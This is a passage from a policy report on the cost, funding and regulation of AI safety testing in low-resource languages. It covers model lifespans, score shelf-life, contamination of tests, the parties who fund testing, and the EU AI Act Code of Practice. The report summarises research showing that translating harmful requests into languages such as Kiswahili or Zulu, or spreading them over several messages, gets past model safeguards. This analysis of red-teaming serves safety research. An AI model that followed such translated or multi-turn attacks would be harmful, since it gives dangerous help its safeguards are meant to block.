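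Attackers have other methods, however. Marx and Dunaiski also translated 55 conversations from a collection of successful attacks that pursue a harmful goal over several messages. Depending on the model, 42 to 71 percent of the conversations produced harmful answers in Kiswahili, and 53 to 84 percent did in English. A developer that reran the 2023 test on each new model would have seen its score improve and missed this weakness. Because the attacks also worked in English, the old test had become a poor measure of safety in that language too.

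### How long models stay in service

gpt-4-0613 was in service for an unusually long time, 40 months. The table below covers nine models released in 2025 and 2026. The retirement dates come from OpenAI's list and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and the release dates come from the models' names.

| Model | Released | Retirement | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
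| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 2027 | 14 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | March 2026 | April 2027 | 13 |

The median is 14 months. It may be a little low, because the table leaves out models that have no retirement date yet and could last longer.

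Developers release new versions much faster than they retire old ones. The three versions of Claude Opus in the table came out three months apart, as did GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI first told customers to replace GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, then changed the recommendation to GPT-6.1 Sol before GPT-5 had shut down. A customer that had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol in Hausa would therefore have had to test again.

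These dates apply to companies that build their own products on a model. The public often loses access sooner. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February, ten months before the model's retirement date for business customers.

Models that anyone can download have no fixed retirement date. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* appeared in October 2026 and tested two models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its scores are useful to anyone who still runs those models, but they are a poor guide to what a ChatGPT user would get. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* calls Llama-3.1-8B "current" in September 2026, which is hard to justify.

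### How long a published score is useful

A simple formula gives the number of months for which people can use a published score:

*useful life = time in service − publication lag*

Publication lag here means the time from the model's release to the publication of the score. It includes any wait before testing starts and the time needed to run the test, grade the answers and write up the results. The table applies the formula to six scores, with all times in months.

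| Study | Model | Time in service | Publication lag | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* | gpt-4-0613 | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Lee and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Marx and Dunaiski | GPT-4o mini | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 nano | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 26 | −1 |
| Marx and Dunaiski | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16 | 19 | −3 |

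A negative number means the score was published after the model was retired. Researchers can still use such a score to understand how models fail, but it can't help anyone choose or repair that model.

Few papers give the dates of their tests, so the time between testing and publication is hard to measure. One exception is the joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, where testing ended in February 2025. Its report came out four months later, in June, and the paper by Vij and colleagues followed in January 2026, eleven months after testing ended.

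For two other papers, the models' retirement dates set a minimum for the time between testing and publication. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku in February 2026, so Marx and Dunaiski must have finished testing it at least three months before their paper came out. Zhang and colleagues must have finished testing Claude 3 Haiku at least a month before theirs came out.

In these examples, much of the lag comes before the test. Marx and Dunaiski published their results 19 months after the release of Claude 3.5 Haiku. If they started testing it a year after release, faster writing or peer review would not have helped much. A developer can avoid the lag by testing a model before releasing it. If the model stays in service for the median of 14 months, the developer's score is useful for all 14, while a score that an outsider publishes six months after release is useful for eight.

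### The cost of keeping a score current

A reusable test is much cheaper than a series of one-off tests. One way to compare them is by cost per model-month. A model-month is one month in which a model is available and has a published score. Two such models in the same month count as two model-months.

A first test in one language costs about $21,850, the midpoint of the earlier budget's range. Of this, $17,400 pays for translated requests, grading rules and other things the tester can reuse. The remaining $4,450 pays for running the test and grading the answers. The table assumes that each model stays in service for 14 months and that a developer releases a new one every three months, or twelve in three years.

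| Approach | Total cost | Model-months | Cost per model-month | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off test of one model, published after six months | $21,850 | 8 | $2,730 | $660 to $4,810 |
| Reusable test of twelve models, each score published after six months | $70,800 | 96 | $740 | $140 to $1,340 |
| Reusable test of twelve models, each score published after one month | $70,800 | 156 | $450 | $80 to $830 |

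Reusing the test cuts the cost per model-month by almost three-quarters. Publishing sooner cuts it further, and this is easier for a tester who already has requests and graders ready. Keeping the requests up to date adds little. Replacing a quarter of the reusable material at the start of the second and third years would cost $8,700, or $56 per model-month in the last row.

A one-off test can still make sense if a tester only wants to know whether a model has a severe problem in a language. But the savings from reuse matter more for a language with a small market than for one with a large market, because a test with a short useful life gives the tester less time to recover its fixed cost.

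In the earlier example, testing and repairing a model in Icelandic cost $30,000 and earned the developer $48,000 a year, or $4,000 a month. The developer needs seven and a half months to recover the cost. If the model is in service for only six months, as GPT-5 was in ChatGPT, the developer loses $6,000.

For Hausa, the public benefit was $77,800 in the first year, including $10,000 worth of knowledge that others could reuse. If that knowledge keeps its full value, the public benefit exceeds the $30,000 cost of a test and repair after about three and a half months. If everyone moved to an untested model after three months, a new test and repair would no longer be worth the cost, even for Hausa.

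Once the reusable material exists, the frequency of releases matters most. The developer in the example gains $13,800 a year from a safe model in Hausa. That pays for three reruns at $4,450 each, but a release every three months would require four. The gain from a safe model in Icelandic would cover ten reruns a year.

Testing, repairing and retesting a new release costs about $12,300, even with a reusable test. The gain from Hausa is enough to cover this once a year, and the gain from Icelandic is enough to cover it three times a year. These estimates are pessimistic if the developer can train the next model on the same examples, since the new version may then need no repair. A developer also has less reason to rerun the test if a release changes very little, but it can't be sure how little the model has changed in Hausa without testing at least a sample.

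### Whether patterns outlast scores

An old test could still be useful if the exact scores change but the pattern across languages stays the same. For example, if a company's models always do worst in Swahili, the company knows to check Swahili first in its next version. The evidence on whether such patterns persist is mixed.

Zhang and colleagues found that both versions of Grok they tested did worst in English, with and without reasoning, even though their overall rates of unsafe answers varied widely. This suggests that a pattern can carry over from one version to the next. But the two versions came out only about two months apart, so we can't tell from them whether the pattern lasts for years.

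Other model families changed more. The same data imply that only one of the two Claude models, released 19 months apart, did worst in English. Both rarely gave unsafe answers, so this could reflect small differences. In the test by Lee and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8B gave unsafe answers 17.4 percentage points more often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, while the Llama 4 model gave them 1.1 points less often. The Llama 4 model was also much larger, which may explain part of the change.

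OpenAI's models show a similar shift. GPT-4 did far worse in Zulu than in English, and the small GPT models from 2024 and 2025 often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. GPT-5.2, the latest model, showed almost no gap between low-resource and high-resource languages. A developer that relied on the earlier pattern would have been right about several models but not about GPT-5.2.

The newest model isn't always the safest. Among the Gemini models that Zhang and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of unsafe answers, at 3.5 percent, and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash had the highest, at 11.8 percent. Changing the randomness setting moved either model's rate by only about one percentage point, so most of the difference comes from the models themselves.

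Lee and colleagues conclude that the gap between languages has largely closed for the leading models. Across their 13 models, 24.5 percent of answers on MultiJail were unsafe in low-resource languages, compared with 22.2 percent in high-resource ones. They report that this 2.3-point difference could be due to chance. That is hard to reconcile with their sample of 81,900 answers, since a difference that size would be far too large to be due to chance if the answers were independent. Some recent models also have much larger gaps than the average, such as 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3. Their evidence supports the conclusion for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but not for every leading model.

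Which requests cause failures seems to vary less from model to model than the ranking of the languages does. Zhang and colleagues left out one company's models at a time and predicted which of their answers would be unsafe from how often other companies' models had failed on the same request in the same language. Given one safe and one unsafe answer, this method identified the unsafe one about 86 percent of the time. Testers can therefore use old results to find the requests most likely to make a new model fail. However, these models came from roughly the same period, so the requests may become less useful for finding failures as models improve.

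There is less evidence on types of harm. Zhang and colleagues found that requests about theft, fraud and weapons were among the most likely to be unexpectedly harder for models in languages other than English, while requests about discrimination were less likely to be. The ranking stayed much the same when they used other reference languages, such as Arabic or Thai. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on using English as the reference, but it may still change with the next version of a model. Testing that would require running the same requests, with the same judge, on several generations of one model family.

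### Refreshing a test without leaking it

The Frontier Model Forum describes safety tests as "living infrastructure" and calls for scheduled updates and protected sets of requests. Its main concern is contamination, which happens when test requests leak into training data. A model that learned to refuse those requests in training can score well and still answer similar ones that weren't in its training data.

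Leaks of test questions into training data are harder to find when the test is multilingual. A developer can search the data for an exact English sentence but may miss a Yoruba translation of it. Most multilingual tests are translations of older English ones, so a leak of the English original can compromise every translation, even one that was never published.

MultiJail has been public for three years, and developers may have trained on it, which could explain some of the improvement since 2023. But leakage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues also used 1,235 requests of their own or from another test, 496 of them newly written, and the models generally gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English. When the researchers removed the tricks from the requests and asked directly, the advantage in Korean shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones. Korean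 also has far more data and richer speakers than Yoruba, so these results may not apply to small-market languages.

Keeping a test private protects it from leaks, but it also means the test is no longer a public good and outsiders can't check the translations. Because MultiJail is public, Zhang and colleagues were able to find that a request about drugging someone's drink had been mistranslated as one about stealing it.

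The Forum wrote its advice for tests on weapons and advanced cyberattacks, where publishing the requests could help an attacker. This reason for keeping tests private is weaker for ordinary requests, such as asking for a scam message in Hausa. Developers also benefit from private tests because outsiders can't easily challenge the results.

A tester can publish most of the requests and keep the rest private. Suppose it publishes 500 of its 700 requests and holds back 200, chosen at random. If a later model answers 4 percent of the published requests unsafely and 12 percent of the private ones, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and leakage is the obvious explanation. The tester can then publish the old private set and write a new one. Replacing all 200 requests would cost about $5,000, based on the midpoint of the earlier budget.

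Zaghouani and colleagues provide their Albanian set only on request. This makes an accidental leak less likely than putting the file on a public website would, but a developer could still ask for the set and train on it.

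## Who pays for the testing that is done

Developers pay for safety tests on their own models. Some disclose which languages they test in, and these are mostly large ones. Most published tests in small-market languages come from governments, universities, volunteers and companies that sell language data. Foundations and aid agencies also fund work in these languages, but mainly to collect data and make AI more useful to their speakers. Few of these funders report how much they spend on safety testing, so most of the dollar figures here are estimates from the earlier budget.

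### What developers test

Developers describe their tests in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company tested the model's responses to harmful requests in seven languages but its general knowledge in 42, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa.

The table below compares this with three other models. The OpenAI entries come from the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, which covers a filter. The Meta entry comes from *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025).

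| Model | Date | What the test measured | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | Safety: harmful and harmless requests | 7: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Russian |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | Ability: general knowledge | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | Ability: knowledge of Indian culture | 11: ten Indian languages and English |
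| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Safety: harmful requests and attacks on safeguards | Not named in the chapters on these tests |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | October 2025 | Ability: general knowledge | 14 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | Safety: red-teaming | 8, six of them high-resource |

Anthropic reports a knowledge score but no safety score for at least 35 languages, likely partly because the knowledge test is much cheaper. Other people have already translated its multiple-choice questions, and a program can mark the answers in a language such as Yoruba without anyone who reads it. At the prices in the earlier budget, a first safety test in 35 more languages would cost about $184,000 to $1.35 million. Repeating it for each new release would cost $25,000 to $287,000.

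Revenue can't be the only thing that decides which languages Anthropic tests. The seven languages it tests include Hindi but not German or Japanese, whose speakers have far more money to spend. The test requests cover 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, including illegal drugs, disordered eating and targeted violence, so Anthropic can use the test to check whether its model follows the company's rules. Such a test includes a scam or slur specific to one language only if someone who knows that language adds it.

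Anthropic also combines the seven languages into one score. Without the instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website, Claude Fable 5.1 responded safely to 94.67 percent of harmful requests. If the languages counted equally and six of them scored 96 percent, the seventh would have scored only 86.7 percent.

Yong and colleagues use published scores for older models in ten languages to show that an average can hide much lower scores in some languages. Vicuna, an early open model, averaged 69 percent safe answers but only 18 percent in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (86 percent against 82) but a lower score in its worst language (63 percent against 70). The researchers recommend that developers publish the worst score as well as the average, which would be free for a developer that already has the results for each language.

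OpenAI bases its main tests of harmful requests on difficult conversations from real use. This makes the tests realistic, but their mix of languages probably reflects the languages of OpenAI's existing customers. If one conversation in 1,000 is in Hausa and OpenAI doesn't adjust for language, a test of 5,000 conversations would contain about five in Hausa. A language with few users would then get little testing even if nobody at OpenAI had decided to neglect it.

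The filter gpt-oss-safeguard shows why testing ability is a poor substitute for testing safety. In OpenAI's tests, it did as well as the model it was built from on professionally translated knowledge questions in 14 languages. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't directly measure how well the filter classifies content. Abdullahi and colleagues did measure that, and found that the larger version did far worse in African languages than in English. Outside researchers had to run the test that a Hausa-speaking customer would need, after OpenAI had paid for an easier one.

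Safety testing across languages was uncommon even among the best models in early 2025. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 models that ranked highly on a popular leaderboard and came with a technical report. Twenty supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and red-teaming in more than one language. The number has probably risen since, and some developers may have done such work without reporting it.

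Yong and colleagues also observe that developers mostly red-team in the languages they used for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. This seems sensible because they intend to support those languages, but a model can also pick up other languages from its original training data, and other people can adapt it to more. For example, developers have adapted Llama 3 to Indonesian, which was not among the eight languages in Meta's red-teaming results. In such a case, Meta has no Indonesian customers to protect, and the company adapting the model may assume that Meta has already made it safe.

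### Tests that developers give away

Some developers also pay for data and tests that their competitors can use. Cohere Labs, the research arm of a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, ran the Aya project with about 3,000 volunteers. It also paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful requests. Cohere can't stop a rival from using what it publishes, but it gains a reputation for multilingual work, which helps it sell to companies outside the English-speaking world.

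This suggests that the free-rider problem is weaker for a company that competes on languages than for one that competes on general ability, but it doesn't disappear. Aya relied on volunteers, so its coverage depended partly on who was willing and able to take part.

Google paid less directly for *UbuntuGuard*. The test's expert-written questions came from a Google project, so the researchers didn't have to recruit experts.

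Developers can also share the cost. MLCommons, an industry consortium whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, runs a safety test called AILuminate. It released the English version in December 2024 and added French, the first additional language, in February 2025. A consortium makes testing each language cheaper for its members, but they still have to agree on which language comes next. They are likely to start with languages in which most of them have customers.

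### Governments

Governments have a reason to pay for testing that developers lack, because they are responsible for people who may never buy a subscription. US developers, for example, have little commercial reason to test in Farsi, because American sanctions largely keep them from selling in Iran, where most Farsi speakers live. But many immigrants to Canada speak Farsi or Cantonese, and the Canadian team tested models in both languages in the joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

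At the earlier budget's prices, testing two models in the exercise's nine languages other than English would cost about $54,000 to $420,000. Split among nine participants, that is at most $47,000 each. The real cost was probably different, because the teams used some machine translation and their staff spent time agreeing on methods. Still, the estimate suggests that cost doesn't keep most governments from testing the main languages spoken in their countries.

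The weakness of this arrangement is that a language is tested only if a government is willing to test it. The ten languages in the exercise did not include Bengali or Hausa, even though Bengali has well over 200 million speakers. A country with many immigrants can fill some of these gaps, as Canada did with Farsi, but it will naturally choose languages that its residents speak.

Governments also tend to pay for single exercises rather than a continuing series. When Singapore repeated its red-teaming challenge in 2026, it switched from cultural stereotypes to data leaks. It learned about a new problem but could not tell whether models had become less prone to stereotypes in Thai or Vietnamese since 2024. Because models stay in service for a median of 14 months, a government that wants to protect speakers of a language has to pay for the same test repeatedly.

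### Foundations and aid agencies

The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a joint commitment from 2026, aims to let 3.4 billion people whose languages AI currently serves poorly use it in their own language and voice within five years. The partners include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and the OpenAI Foundation. They also include three of the main regional language technology groups: Masakhane in Africa, AI4Bharat at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and AI Singapore, a national research programme.

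The partners plan to build open language data, develop tests that track progress, turn the data into working tools, and follow responsible practices. The commitment includes no funding amounts or target for safety testing. The responsible practices it lists are privacy, consent and control over data. These protect the people who supply recordings and text, but they don't show whether a model will write a convincing scam message in Hausa.

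Each side can benefit from this emphasis. The Gates Foundation wants farmers, students and health workers to get information they don't currently get, and the first obstacle is a model that can't understand them. Developers get free data that improves their products in markets where collecting it themselves might not be profitable. Nobody in this arrangement needs to test how models respond to harmful requests to reach the stated goal.

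Paying for data first is defensible. Song and colleagues, writing for the Korea AI Safety Institute and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), argue that most low-resource languages can't yet be systematically tested for safety. A model's refusal of a harmful request is meaningful only if the model understood the request. They propose working in stages, starting with whether a model recognises the script and understands the language, then whether it follows instructions and reasons in context, and eventually full safety training and monitoring.

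This argument holds for running the tests but is a weaker reason to delay paying for them. A successful data project removes the accidental protection that *AfriGuard* found in models with poor Wolof, perhaps in a single release. If nobody starts writing the safety test until the model is fluent, people will use it for months before anyone checks it. The test's requests and grading rules stay usable for years, so a funder could pay for them while still funding the data and have them ready in time.

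Preparing the tests would not cost much. At the midpoint of the earlier budget, the reusable part of a test costs $17,400 per language, or about $1.7 million for 100 languages. Even five times that amount would be less than a cent for each of the 3.4 billion people. For many of these languages, finding people who can write and check the requests is likely to be harder than finding the money. A data project has an advantage here because it has already recruited speakers.

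A project can succeed at collecting data without producing a safety test. The Chichewa audio from the World Bank's project in Malawi should help developers build better speech tools, but to measure refusals they would also need harmful requests and people to grade the answers.

Aid agencies support some safety work, which covers different harms from those in a developer's usage policy. UNDP's Trust and Safety Re-imagination Lab supports 17 organisations and teams. One, Migrasia, has linked unreliable AI translation to the exploitation of migrant workers who depend on it for legal and employment matters. Others work on scams, disinformation and gender-based violence.

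A standard safety test would miss Migrasia's problem. A worker who asks a chatbot to explain a contract is making a harmless request, and the test would count a fluent but wrong answer as neither a refusal nor a harmful response. An organisation that hears from the victims is more likely to notice this failure than a tester who starts from a list of forbidden subjects. But the organisation's cases can be hard to score, because the scorer has to know the worker's rights as well as the language.

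UNDP also runs Local Language Accelerators in countries including Mexico, Namibia and Serbia, where local communities decide who owns the data and how to share any revenue from it. The accelerators fund language data rather than safety, though the same speakers could help write tests. Song and colleagues give no budget for either programme.

### Universities

Academic researchers have built most of the public tests of AI in languages other than English. In a study for Microsoft Research, *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) examined 51 collections of these tests, containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. Researchers were the main creators, while community volunteers and paid crowdworkers made up a small minority.

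The 51 collections mostly measure ability. The ten best-resourced languages typically have tests in 14 of the 15 categories, which include mathematics, coding and safety, while the 160 languages with the least data typically have tests in one to three. For these 160 languages, translation accounts for 29 percent of the coverage and safety for 1 percent.

Uppadhyay and colleagues overstate the gap when they conclude that safety coverage for low-resource languages is effectively nonexistent. They count only about 25 cases of a safety dataset covering a language, but XSafety, MultiJail and IndicSafe alone account for 32 (ten, ten and twelve languages), so the survey must have left out at least some of the specialised safety tests. Its comparison is better evidence of what general-purpose collections include. A developer that relies on those collections will learn much more about how well a model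 translates than about its refusals.

In their survey, Uppadhyay and colleagues put languages with only one dataset at 36 or 37 percent of the total, but the count they give, 48 out of 219, is 22 percent. On either figure, many languages have only one dataset, so nobody can check its results against another.

Swahili is an encouraging exception. It appears in at least 19 datasets, as do Chinese, Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. Its market is much smaller than that of Chinese or Spanish, so commercial demand is unlikely to explain its coverage. Active research networks in Africa are a more likely explanation. According to the survey, sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of material written directly in the local language because of projects built specifically for African languages, including Masakhane's. Across all regions, 56 percent of the coverage is translated from English.

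Safety research has been more concentrated on English. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers published from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the main professional association for language technology. Among the 72 percent that were about AI safety, English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language. English-only papers outnumbered papers covering other languages by five in 2020 and by 83 in 2024.

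Languages with less data appeared mostly in papers that covered many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, alongside about 30 others. Such a paper can show that a model does worse in Afrikaans but has little room to explain why or to examine harms specific to South Africa.

These counts probably miss some relevant work, because Yong and colleagues searched the abstracts for "safe" or "safety" and would have missed a paper on hate speech in Amharic that used neither word. They also had a stake in the subject, since three of the five worked at Cohere Labs and another advises Snorkel AI, which sells software and services for preparing AI data. These ties don't make the counts wrong, and the team published its labels so others could check them.

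The situation has also improved since 2024. *AfriGuard*, *UbuntuGuard*, *IndicSafe* and the Albanian test by Zaghouani and colleagues all appeared in 2026. Together they cover languages such as Twi, Wolof and Albanian, which the safety tests in the developer table above don't include.

Academic researchers have some incentive to create safety tests for languages with small commercial markets, because it is easier to publish the first such test in Wolof than in English. But papers on a single language other than English were 46 percent more likely than English-only papers to appear at workshops, which usually carry less prestige than the main conferences. Researchers also get much less credit for running an existing Wolof test on a new model than for creating the test. Universities are therefore better at producing reusable tests than at keeping the scores up to date.

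Universities' spending on this testing is hard to estimate. Only 17 of the 51 collections that Uppadhyay and colleagues examined include any information about what data labellers were paid, and only eight have a description of the labellers. Developers also fund some of the testing that universities publish, as with Sanmi Koyejo's funding at Stanford.

### Volunteers and small grants

Volunteers can cover languages that no institution has chosen, but they work slowly. The *SASEA Language Working Group*, a project for eight languages of South and Southeast Asia, including Telugu, Bengali and Khmer, asks members for about two hours a week. Its sponsor is Future Ethics, a company that says it led Singapore's multilingual safety evaluation in 2024.

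At two hours a week, one volunteer would need four to seven months to grade 700 answers. A developer that releases a model every three months would replace the model being tested before the volunteer finished. Five volunteers per language could do the work in about four to six weeks. Over a year, each would contribute about 100 hours, worth $1,900 to $5,400 at the wages in the earlier budget.

The group's plans also show how easily safety work turns into data work. Future Ethics wants to know whether a model would recognise signs of suicidal distress in Tamil or Thai, a good question that few existing tests address. But its three main planned products are a large collection of text, experiments in training models on that text, and a set of tests of what models can do in the eight languages.

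Regional groups such as AI Singapore and AI4Bharat have spent more of their effort on building models than on testing their safety. AI Singapore built SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, and collects data for the region with Google. AI4Bharat built a Hindi model called Airavata, though it also made IndicBias, a test for bias. These groups have much of the expertise that a safety test needs, but their priority is understandable because the people they serve first want a model that works in their language.

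Some researchers have very little money for this testing. On Manifund, a website where donors fund research and charitable projects, two early-career researchers are asking for between $600 and $3,600 to expand a pilot study of how models answer ambiguous or risky questions in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and English. In the pilot, the models' answers tended to rely on evidence when the language was English and on community ties when it was one of the Indian languages. The researchers had raised no money for the project when they posted the request.

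The project's full request is less than $5,250, the cost of the cheapest first test of one language in the earlier budget. The first $600 would go on access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so donors would be paying these developers to let researchers test their products. Free access for researchers would cost a developer very little and would remove the project's most basic expense.

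With more money, the researchers would add Mandarin and Cantonese, then Spanish and French, and aim for a major conference in 2027. They have good scientific reasons, such as comparing French in Europe with French in Africa. But the plan shows that extra money for multilingual safety doesn't automatically go to small-market languages. Studies of larger languages are relevant to more people, and collaborators who speak those languages are easier to find. A funder that wants a test in Punjabi therefore has to request that language specifically.

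### Companies that sell language data

Welo Data paid for the widest of the recent safety tests. Generating the test's roughly 210,000 answers would cost about $17,000 to $42,000 at the current price of GPT-6.2 Astra, assuming that each answer uses two to five times as many tokens as it would in English. That is a modest expense for a study that advertises the company's main product to every large AI developer.

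The commercial purpose also helps to explain the design. A company that sells work in many languages benefits from showing a problem in as many as possible, and machine translation makes that affordable. The resulting test is useful for identifying where models might be failing, but it has much less depth in each language than a test such as *AfriGuard*, which covers far fewer languages.

Data companies also do safety work that the public never sees. Anthropic hires people through data-work platforms to compare answers, evaluate safety and try to defeat its models' safeguards. It requires the platforms to commit to fair pay and safe working conditions, but its description of this work omits wages, budget and languages.

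Developers may pay for more testing in small-market languages than the published record shows. A customer in Kano cannot tell whether a developer hired 20 Hausa-speaking testers last year or none.

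## What the EU AI Act requires for small languages

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't require developers to test their models in any particular language. But developers of the most capable models must look for serious risks and check that their safeguards work, which is hard to do properly in English alone. Whether that amounts to a duty to test in Maltese or Wolof depends on how the European Commission interprets a few general clauses. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce them only in August 2026.

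### The duty to evaluate

The main duty is in Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, attack it to find weaknesses, and assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level".

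The article is short, and the details are in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code's chapter on safety and security sets out how a developer can comply. A developer that doesn't follow the Code has to show compliance in some other way, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

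The 40-page chapter doesn't name any language or require tests in more than one. Its closest requirement is that developers evaluate a model in the relevant "modalities", which means text, images, audio and video. A developer that tested only English text would still have covered the text modality.

Few companies have to comply. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting said they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would be covered. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it.

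### Clauses that could require a test in a small language

Appendix 3.3, on safeguards, is the best basis for requiring such a test. Suppose a model could help plan a cyberattack, and its developer considers the risk acceptable only because the model refuses to help. The more the developer relies on those refusals, the more thoroughly it must test them, including against jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). It must also consider how people have got around them before. Researchers have published translation-based attacks since 2023, so testing only in English would miss a well-known method.

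The appendix also requires "at least state-of-the-art techniques", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, beyond what developers accept as best practice. Migone tested 78 languages other than English using translated requests, so the AI Office could reasonably argue that testing in only one language is no longer enough. A developer could reply that screening an English translation of every request protects all languages, but it would still have to test the screening in several languages to show that it works.

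Appendix 3.2 gives limited grounds for requiring tests in small languages. It requires developers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could. Testers usually do this by questioning a version with few safeguards in a language it knows well. Misusers can translate their requests into a small language, but a model that can explain how to make a weapon in Hausa can almost certainly explain it in English too. The small language matters for whether the model refuses, which Appendix 3.3 covers. Appendix 3.2 also requires tests to match the expected context of use, which could include the user's language, though its examples are software and tools.

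Appendix 3.1 requires external validity, meaning that test results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. If a tenth of a model's users write in languages the developer never tested, its English results may be a poor guide to how it behaves for those users. However, one accepted way to show external validity is to document how the test differs from real use, so a developer might satisfy the requirement partly by reporting that it tested only in English.

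### When a developer has to test again

Test results go out of date as developers replace their models, and the Code partly allows for this. A developer must complete a full risk assessment before releasing a model. If the model is among its most capable, the developer must then send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months under Measure 7.6. A model in service for the median 14 months would need updates after six and twelve months.

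The six-month rule may not lead to many new tests. Developers can skip an update if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. If a developer releases a new model every three months, the old one may no longer be among its most capable when the first update is due. The assessment before each release is a more reliable occasion for testing in Maltese, although developers can reuse earlier work that still applies.

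Outside researchers could also force an update, because a developer must revise its report when new evidence seriously undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If a university showed that translating requests into Maltese defeated a model's safeguards against cyberattacks, the developer would have to address that result. A finding that the model sometimes insults people in Maltese probably wouldn't require an update.

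The Code makes such research cheaper by requiring developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards (Samwald et al.). Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Free access would remove the first expense of a small project like the Hindi and Punjabi study seeking $600 for model access. But the developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and the access is for studying systemic risk, so a project on ambiguous everyday questions might not qualify.

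A recital on cooperation describes the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure but creates no duty to share them. The savings from sharing could be large. The reusable part of a test costs about $17,400 per language at the midpoint of the earlier budget. If providers split that evenly, each would pay $3,480 with 5 providers or $1,160 with 15.

### Clauses that limit the duty

The Code requires effort in proportion to the risk, and a developer could argue that small languages carry little risk. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) sorts the 24 official EU languages by how much web text exists in each. About 2.2 million people in the EU, or about 0.5 percent of those counted, have one of the low-resource languages as their first mother tongue.

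That is a good argument for spending less on testing for harms to the speakers themselves, but not for ignoring translated attacks, whose victims can be anywhere.

A second limit is an exemption for models "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. It frees the developer from outside evaluation, six-monthly updates and publishing a summary of its report. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant quick tests, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and the developer must know of no difference that would.

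Suppose a new model matches the old one on tests in English but writes much better Maltese. The old model may have seemed safe in Maltese only because it was too incoherent to be useful, a pattern Azime and colleagues found in several African languages. A developer that never tested in Maltese wouldn't detect the change, so it could claim the exemption in good faith for a model that had become more dangerous.

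The narrowest limit is the definition of systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The Code names four that every developer must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Developers must also consider other risks, and the Code's examples include discrimination, hateful content and threats to economic security. But most ordinary harms in a standard safety test, such as helping someone find a stranger's address, probably don't meet the definition.

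### Documentation for regulators and customers

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models, not just the most capable ones. The developer must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limitations. Annexes XI and XII list what to include, such as the type and origin of the training and test data. For models with systemic risk, the documentation for the AI Office must also cover evaluation methods and results, and any adversarial testing. Neither annex requires results for each language.

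A Maltese bank that wants to build a customer service chatbot could reasonably argue that weak safeguards in Maltese are a limitation it needs to know about. But the developer can disclose only what it knows, and the duty to document doesn't oblige it to test in Maltese. The duty might slightly discourage testing, since a test that finds a weakness gives the developer something to disclose.

The Act also exempts providers of free and open-source models from these documentation duties, unless the models pose systemic risk. Small companies and universities working in languages with few resources often adapt such models, so they may receive the least information.

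### Systems for hiring, benefits and asylum

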